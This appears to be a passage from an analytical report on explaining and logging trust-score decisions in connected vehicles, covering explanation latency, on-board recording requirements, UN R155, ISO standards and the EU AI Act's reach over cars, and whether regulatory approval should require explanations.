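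### Before approval, on the road and after a crash

Before approval, engineers have months to look for bad dependencies, so they can use slow methods. Researchers do not yet treat this search as a standard part of evaluating trust models. Xu and colleagues list interpretability under reliability and suggest measuring it with tools such as Shapley values. But when they grade published systems, a system can earn the top mark for reliability even if nobody can explain its decisions, as long as it analyses how changes in trust affect a service and counters attacks on the trust score.

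On the road, the time limit rules out many explanation methods. For emergency braking, Xu and colleagues allow less than 100 milliseconds in total to receive, check and score a message and respond to it. They also estimate that a graph neural network must be smaller than 100 megabytes to run on NVIDIA's Drive Xavier, a car computer that performs 10 to 30 trillion operations a second.

The timings that Nazat and colleagues published for a random forest work out to about 16 seconds per decision for SHAP and 0.16 seconds for LIME. A car doing 108 km/h travels 477 metres in the time SHAP takes and nearly 5 metres in the time LIME takes. Better hardware would help, and some versions of SHAP are much faster for tree models. An additive model needs no extra time to explain a decision, because it calculates each input's contribution while computing the score.

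A driver could not read an explanation in time, even if it appeared instantly. A program could use the explanation instead, for example to reject any score that depends mainly on the sender's identity. But that program would be part of the trust model, and engineers would have to test it like the rest. It would also use computing power, and Xu and colleagues warn that a detector that uses too many resources can block a car's normal services and so cause misbehaviour itself.

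After a crash, investigators can spend 16 seconds, or 16 hours, on a single decision. They are limited mainly by what the car recorded.

### What the car has to record

To rerun A's decision about B, an investigator needs more than the score. The record should include:

- B's message exactly as A received it, with its signature and certificate
- the sensor readings and other vehicles' messages that A used, with the time of each
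- the inputs that A calculated from them, such as plausibility
- anything the model had stored about B, including past interactions and recommendations
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the score, the threshold at that moment, any rule that changed the result, and what A did

An investigator needs the raw message to discover that A had calculated plausibility wrongly, and she needs the calculated inputs because she would otherwise have to assume that the car's software had processed the message as intended. The manufacturer also has to archive every version of the network, along with the baseline messages it uses for SHAP, because the car will probably have a newer version by the time anyone investigates.

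Storage is manageable if the car keeps only the important moments. Suppose A hears 50 vehicles, each sending ten 300-byte messages a second. An hour of these messages takes up 540 megabytes, but the last 30 seconds take up only 4.5 megabytes. A could keep overwriting a 30-second record and save it permanently when something happens.

If A saves the record only when it crashes, it will lose the evidence when it ignores a warning and narrowly misses the stopped car, and the next driver hits that car. A should therefore also save the record when it brakes hard because of a warning, and when its own sensors contradict a recent trust decision. The event data recorder that European law requires in new cars is not enough, because it stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash, but not the warnings the car received or the scores it gave them.

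Without such a record, investigators may rely on whatever account the system can generate. Dykstra warns that plausible explanations can replace evidence, particularly when the software that made a decision also describes it in fluent prose.

### Vehicle and aviation rules

Most of the documents engineers cite in this area are advisory. The main exception for vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which the EU and many countries outside it apply when approving new vehicle types.

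| Document | Status | What it asks for | Explanations of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | binding where countries apply it | management of cyber risks, detection of attacks, and data for investigating them | not required |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | voluntary standard | a process for finding and treating cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life | not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification | a reasoned argument, with evidence, that AI in a vehicle is safe | one possible kind of evidence |
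| ETSI's misbehaviour reporting | voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | a standard report of suspicious messages | the suspicious observation and supporting messages |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | advice | assurance of the training process, and explanations suited to different users | recommended |

Regulation 155 lists Sybil attacks and false messages between vehicles among the threats that manufacturers must consider. Its listed remedy for forged messages is to verify that a message is authentic and unaltered, but a false warning from B would pass that check. The regulation also requires manufacturers to provide the means to analyse attempted and successful attacks. This supports keeping a record, but a manufacturer could comply without explaining any trust score.

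Voluntary standards can still matter, because a manufacturer can use ISO/SAE 21434 to help show that its processes satisfy Regulation 155, and a car maker can write any of these standards into a supplier's contract. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the closest of these standards to the safety case above.

ETSI's reports describe specific observations, such as an implausible speed, and include the signed messages. A low score from a neural network doesn't fit that format well, because the investigating authority needs to know what was wrong with B's messages. The car could run hand-written checks on any message the network rejects, but it should not report a failed check as the cause of the rejection unless someone has tested that explanation.

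In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explanations that engineers and investigators need before or after a flight from those that crews need during one. In November 2025 the agency proposed a more formal set of specifications and guidance.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act has the strongest wording on transparency. *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 12 requires these systems to keep automatic logs, and *Article 13* also requires instructions for interpreting those logs. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. None of these articles prescribes SHAP or any other method of explanation.

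These duties do not apply directly to cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps a separate arrangement for products, including cars and aircraft, whose safety laws are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in these products, little of the Act applies beyond the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and articles that amend other laws.

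One of those amendments could indirectly extend the transparency rules to cars. The European Commission's *Article 109* states that when the Commission writes detailed vehicle-safety rules for AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The law firm Mishcon's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* has the same wording for vehicle approval, and Mishcon's *Article 108* has it for civil aviation. The requirements include logging, transparency and human oversight. A's manufacturer has no direct duty under them until the Commission turns them into vehicle rules, and "taken into account" leaves open how strict those rules will be.

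The indirect route covers only safety components. Under the amended definition, these are components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A model that decides whether A brakes would almost certainly qualify, but one that only rates parking tips would not.

The same trust model could face different rules elsewhere:

- **A roadside computer.** The Act's third annex includes safety components used in managing road traffic, so a model that filters warnings for a road authority could be high-risk. Articles 12 to 14 would then apply directly from 2 December 2027. If the same type and model was already on the market by then, the provider could wait to comply until the design changed significantly, but only until 2 August 2030 at the latest, because the system is meant for a public authority.
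- **An industrial controller.** The European Union moved machinery into Section B in July. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, including rules on keeping logs, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, but it would not help someone injured at the bend. According to Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organisation bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. A's model is not on that list. A model for managing road traffic may be, but Article 86 excludes that category. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical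 effect before then.

### Should approval depend on an explanation?

Tate treats explanation as one part of an assurance case and testing as the source of the case's evidence. In his view, explanations are useful when they help people rely on a system appropriately or increase confidence in the claims made for it. The second criterion is too broad, because an unfaithful explanation can also increase confidence.

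Medicine offers an argument for judging a system by its results. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. An authority that relied on this explanation would have approved them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths. Of 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

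A treatment or system can be useful even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder long before anyone had a settled account of how it works. If an opaque trust model prevented more crashes than any interpretable one, refusing to approve it would lead to more deaths.

A good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. Tate describes software that helped doctors find cancers in medical images during controlled experiments. In practice it raised costs without improving detection, perhaps because doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A's simulated attackers may also be a poor guide to real ones.

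Aviation shows why testing alone may not be enough. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the arithmetic used above for warnings, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for 342 years. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed the software, and expect them to trace critical code back to its requirements.

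The Boeing 737 Max's flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down because of a reading from a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Someone who knew the software depended on one sensor could have asked what would happen if it failed, without waiting for a test flight. Boeing's engineers did know which sensor the software used, though, so this information helps only if someone with the authority to stop approval understands it and acts.

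The disagreement is largely about whether tests can represent the conditions of use. Tests can represent true warnings on ordinary roads fairly well, but not attacks that nobody has invented yet. Frequent updates cause a similar problem. In one of Dykstra's examples, a software update to an automated insulin-delivery system can affect both security and treatment. Engineers who know what the old and new versions depend on have a better idea of which tests to repeat.

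A sensible approval rule for A would require good test results and limits on the harm a wrong score can do, whatever kind of model A uses. Because tests cannot cover future attackers, the rule should also require evidence of what the model depends on. The authority could ask the manufacturer to show that changing B's temporary identity does not change A's decision, and to replay any recorded rejection on request. A general demand for "an explanation" would be too weak, since a manufacturer could satisfy it with an untested plot.
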